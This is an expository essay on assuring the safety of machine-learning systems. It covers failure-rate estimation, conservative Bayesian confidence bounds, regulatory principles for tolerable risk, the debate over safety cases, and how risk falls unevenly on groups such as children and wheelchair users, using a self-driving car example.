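Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built an argument of this kind for networks that classify images. One of their examples is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They used HAZOP, an older method of hazard analysis that looks for deviations such as "too late" or "wrong value", then a fault tree to connect the network's mistakes to accidents. In one branch, the network misclassifies an object and the robot comes too close to it. Engineers can work back through the tree from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable misclassification rate.

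To estimate the actual rate, they divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The sum has the same form as p. Testers estimate λᵢ by running the network on many slightly different inputs from the same cell. If the cell contains a labelled image, they can use its label for all those inputs.

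The method relies on seven assumptions. One is that the collected data represent actual use. Another, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify, is that the estimates for different cells are independent. The riskiest assumption is that the network's majority answer is correct in cells with no labelled data. As a result, a cell that the network gets almost entirely wrong is counted as almost entirely right. This may help explain why, in their main worked example, the method estimated an error rate of 0.49% when the network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%.

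Dong and colleagues report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% for that example, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives this bound only if the figure they list as the variance, 0.000004, is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. Either bound depends on the assumptions being true. They also acknowledge that their argument covers only classification, not whether the robot detects objects in time, locates them correctly and keeps track of them.

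### Doubt about the claim itself

Any step in a safety argument may be wrong by more than the people who wrote it allowed for. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong safety assessments, and list omissions in the hazard analysis among the possible causes. They want engineers to use conservative Bayesian inference to include this doubt in the risk they report.

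Bayesian reasoning treats an unknown quantity such as p as uncertain, and updates beliefs about it as evidence arrives. Normally, experts must first say how likely they consider every possible value of p, which they find very hard. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask for just one statement: that the failure probability is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. They then use the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits it. Before the system has run, those beliefs put probability 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y, and probability x on certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand, meaning the next occasion when the system has to act, is therefore at most

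y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

Suppose someone is 95% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁵ and knows nothing about how high it could be otherwise. Then the doubt x is 0.05, the bound y is 10⁻⁵, and the lowest probability of failure they can defend is about 5%. Reducing y to 10⁻⁹ without reducing x would still leave it at about 5%.

Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason less strictly when the UK licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software that would shut down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴), but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure in 1,000 (10⁻³) would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴ could be certain of 10⁻³. By the formula, this step requires 99.91% confidence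 in 10⁻⁴. Later tests supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

Failure-free use reduces the figure quickly. The table applies their method to someone who starts out 95% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁵.

| Demands without a failure | Defensible probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

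A single success rules out a failure probability of 1. After n successes, the worst case is a failure probability of about 1/n, and the 5% of doubt adds roughly 0.019/n to the estimate. However long the system runs, the estimate never falls below 10⁻⁵, because the expert claimed nothing stronger.

These figures assume that the demands represent normal use and that somebody notices every failure. They also describe the average over all contexts. A hundred ordinary decisions by the car would probably include no hidden pedestrian, so they would provide almost no evidence about that context. If the first demands occur on public roads, other road users bear the risk that the claim is wrong.

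Makers can reduce that early risk with "backup claims", the term *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) uses for weaker claims that hold even if the main one is false. Suppose a separate radar would stop the car at least 99% of the times the network fails. The defensible probability of an unstopped failure on the first demand is then 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the original 5%. The advantage disappears after about 100 demands without a failure, because that experience alone rules out nearly all the failure probabilities that the backup claim rules out.

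An expert who thinks the software may be perfect can also make a stronger claim. In one example by Bishop and colleagues, the expert is 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the expert can defend a failure probability of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if they initially gave the software a 50% chance of having no faults. A stochastic policy with the usual last layer can't benefit from this, because it gives every unsafe action a probability above zero.

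### Confidence and belief

The 95% in this calculation is a degree of belief, whereas a test's 95% confidence level is how often its procedure gives a correct bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) contrasts the two approaches. How strongly someone should believe a particular bound also depends on what they knew before the test.

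Suppose a network completes 300,000 tests without an unsafe action, which gives a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁵ on p, the probability of an unsafe action per test. Suppose also that 1% of the networks from the same training process are good, with p = 10⁻⁶, and the other 99% are bad, with p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A good network passes the test 74% of the time and a bad one 1.1% of the time. Because bad networks are so common, only 40% of the networks that pass are good. If half the networks had been good to begin with, the figure would be 98.5%, even though the test result and the confidence bound would be the same.

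Bayesian and classical 95% confidence are easy to confuse because they sometimes give nearly identical numbers. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% Bayesian confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000, if every probability from 0 to 1 was considered equally likely at the start. The classical procedure requires 4,603 failure-free demands for the same confidence level and bound.

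### What counts as tolerable

Even a well-supported hazard rate doesn't show that the hazard is acceptable. Dong and colleagues describe four principles that regulators use to decide this.

| Principle | What the developer must show | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing the risk further would take unreasonable cost or effort | UK law, including nuclear energy |
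| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | The new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones | French railways |
| Substantially equivalent | The device is equivalent to one already on the market | US medical devices |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system doesn't significantly increase the risk to the people least likely to die of natural causes | – |

Under ALARP, the car's makers would have to explain why they don't make the car slow down beside parked vans, even if it meets a numerical limit. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark for many learned systems. But for their own underwater robot, they found too few records of how well human divers and remote operators do the same job.

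Safety standards have given little guidance on how confident developers should be in their estimates. According to Bishop and colleagues, the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 required more evidence for its stricter safety levels but did not specify how much evidence would justify a given degree of confidence. The UK's 2006 nuclear safety principles gave better guidance, requiring independent teams to check both the software and its test programme.

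Guidance on machine learning was also limited. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) and concluded that no certification method for such software existed yet. They noted that an early version of the car industry standard ISO 21448 offered no strict criteria for problems such as inputs unlike the training data, so a developer could follow that version without having a numerical target to meet.

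### The dispute over safety cases

Leveson argues that hazard analysis can't prove a system safe, and calls the attempt "futile" in a slide quoted in *All we can do is find problems*. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she also objects to how much effort people put into assuring safety after the design is finished. She would rather they used the analysis to set safety requirements while the design can still change.

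Her objection is strongest against the claim that the unsafe sets are complete. The makers could run a billion more tests without discovering that gentle braking belonged in one of those sets.

Hawkins defends safety cases but accepts that many are poor. The best-known example is the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In his report on the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "riddled with errors" and virtually worthless, but concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

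Hawkins proposes searching for weaknesses while writing the argument. At each level of the argument, the developers look for reasons their claims might be false and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the developers revise it when the system or its use changes. For the car, someone would have to ask which unsafe actions the analysts had left out, and might think of gentle braking. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump but gives no evidence that it prevents accidents.

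In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha, replied to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). He pointed out that detailed rules have the same weakness as safety cases, because they also imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. His answer to developers' bias is a capable regulator who challenges the argument. He also found no source for Leveson's statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil.

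Both sides acknowledge that there are few rigorous studies, and Wilkinson adds that major accidents are too rare to separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that changes. Both also have a stake, since Leveson developed STPA and Wilkinson helped develop the UK's offshore safety-case system. Leveson is right that no argument can prove that the list of unsafe actions is complete. But somebody still has to decide whether to release the car, and a written argument lets outsiders see that the decision depends on that list.

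### Who bears the risk

The average risk can be tolerable even when the risk to one group is high. Suppose one hidden pedestrian in five is a child, and the network fails to brake for 6% of the children and 1% of the adults. The average is still 2%, so p is still 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose an update then fails for 7% of the children and 0.5% of the adults. The average falls to 1.8%, and p falls with it, but the risk to children rises by a sixth.

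The four principles for tolerable risk don't require developers to spread the risk evenly. A car could meet GALE by injuring fewer passengers and more pedestrians, as long as total injuries did not rise. MEM comes closest to protecting a particular group, because it is based on the lowest natural death rate, which is usually that of older children. But it limits only how much the new system adds to their risk, so an update that made the car more dangerous to children could still pass if the car rarely encountered them.

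A separate limit for each group would catch the problem. In the million tests, the original network would fail to brake for about 12 of roughly 200 hidden children and about 8 of roughly 800 hidden adults. The difference would be obvious if the simulator recorded which pedestrians were children.

Smaller groups need separate tests. If one hidden pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a million random tests will include about one. To show that the network fails for fewer than 1% of hidden wheelchair users, the makers need 299 encounters without a failure, which would take about 300 million random tests. If they put a wheelchair user behind the van in every test, they would need only 299.
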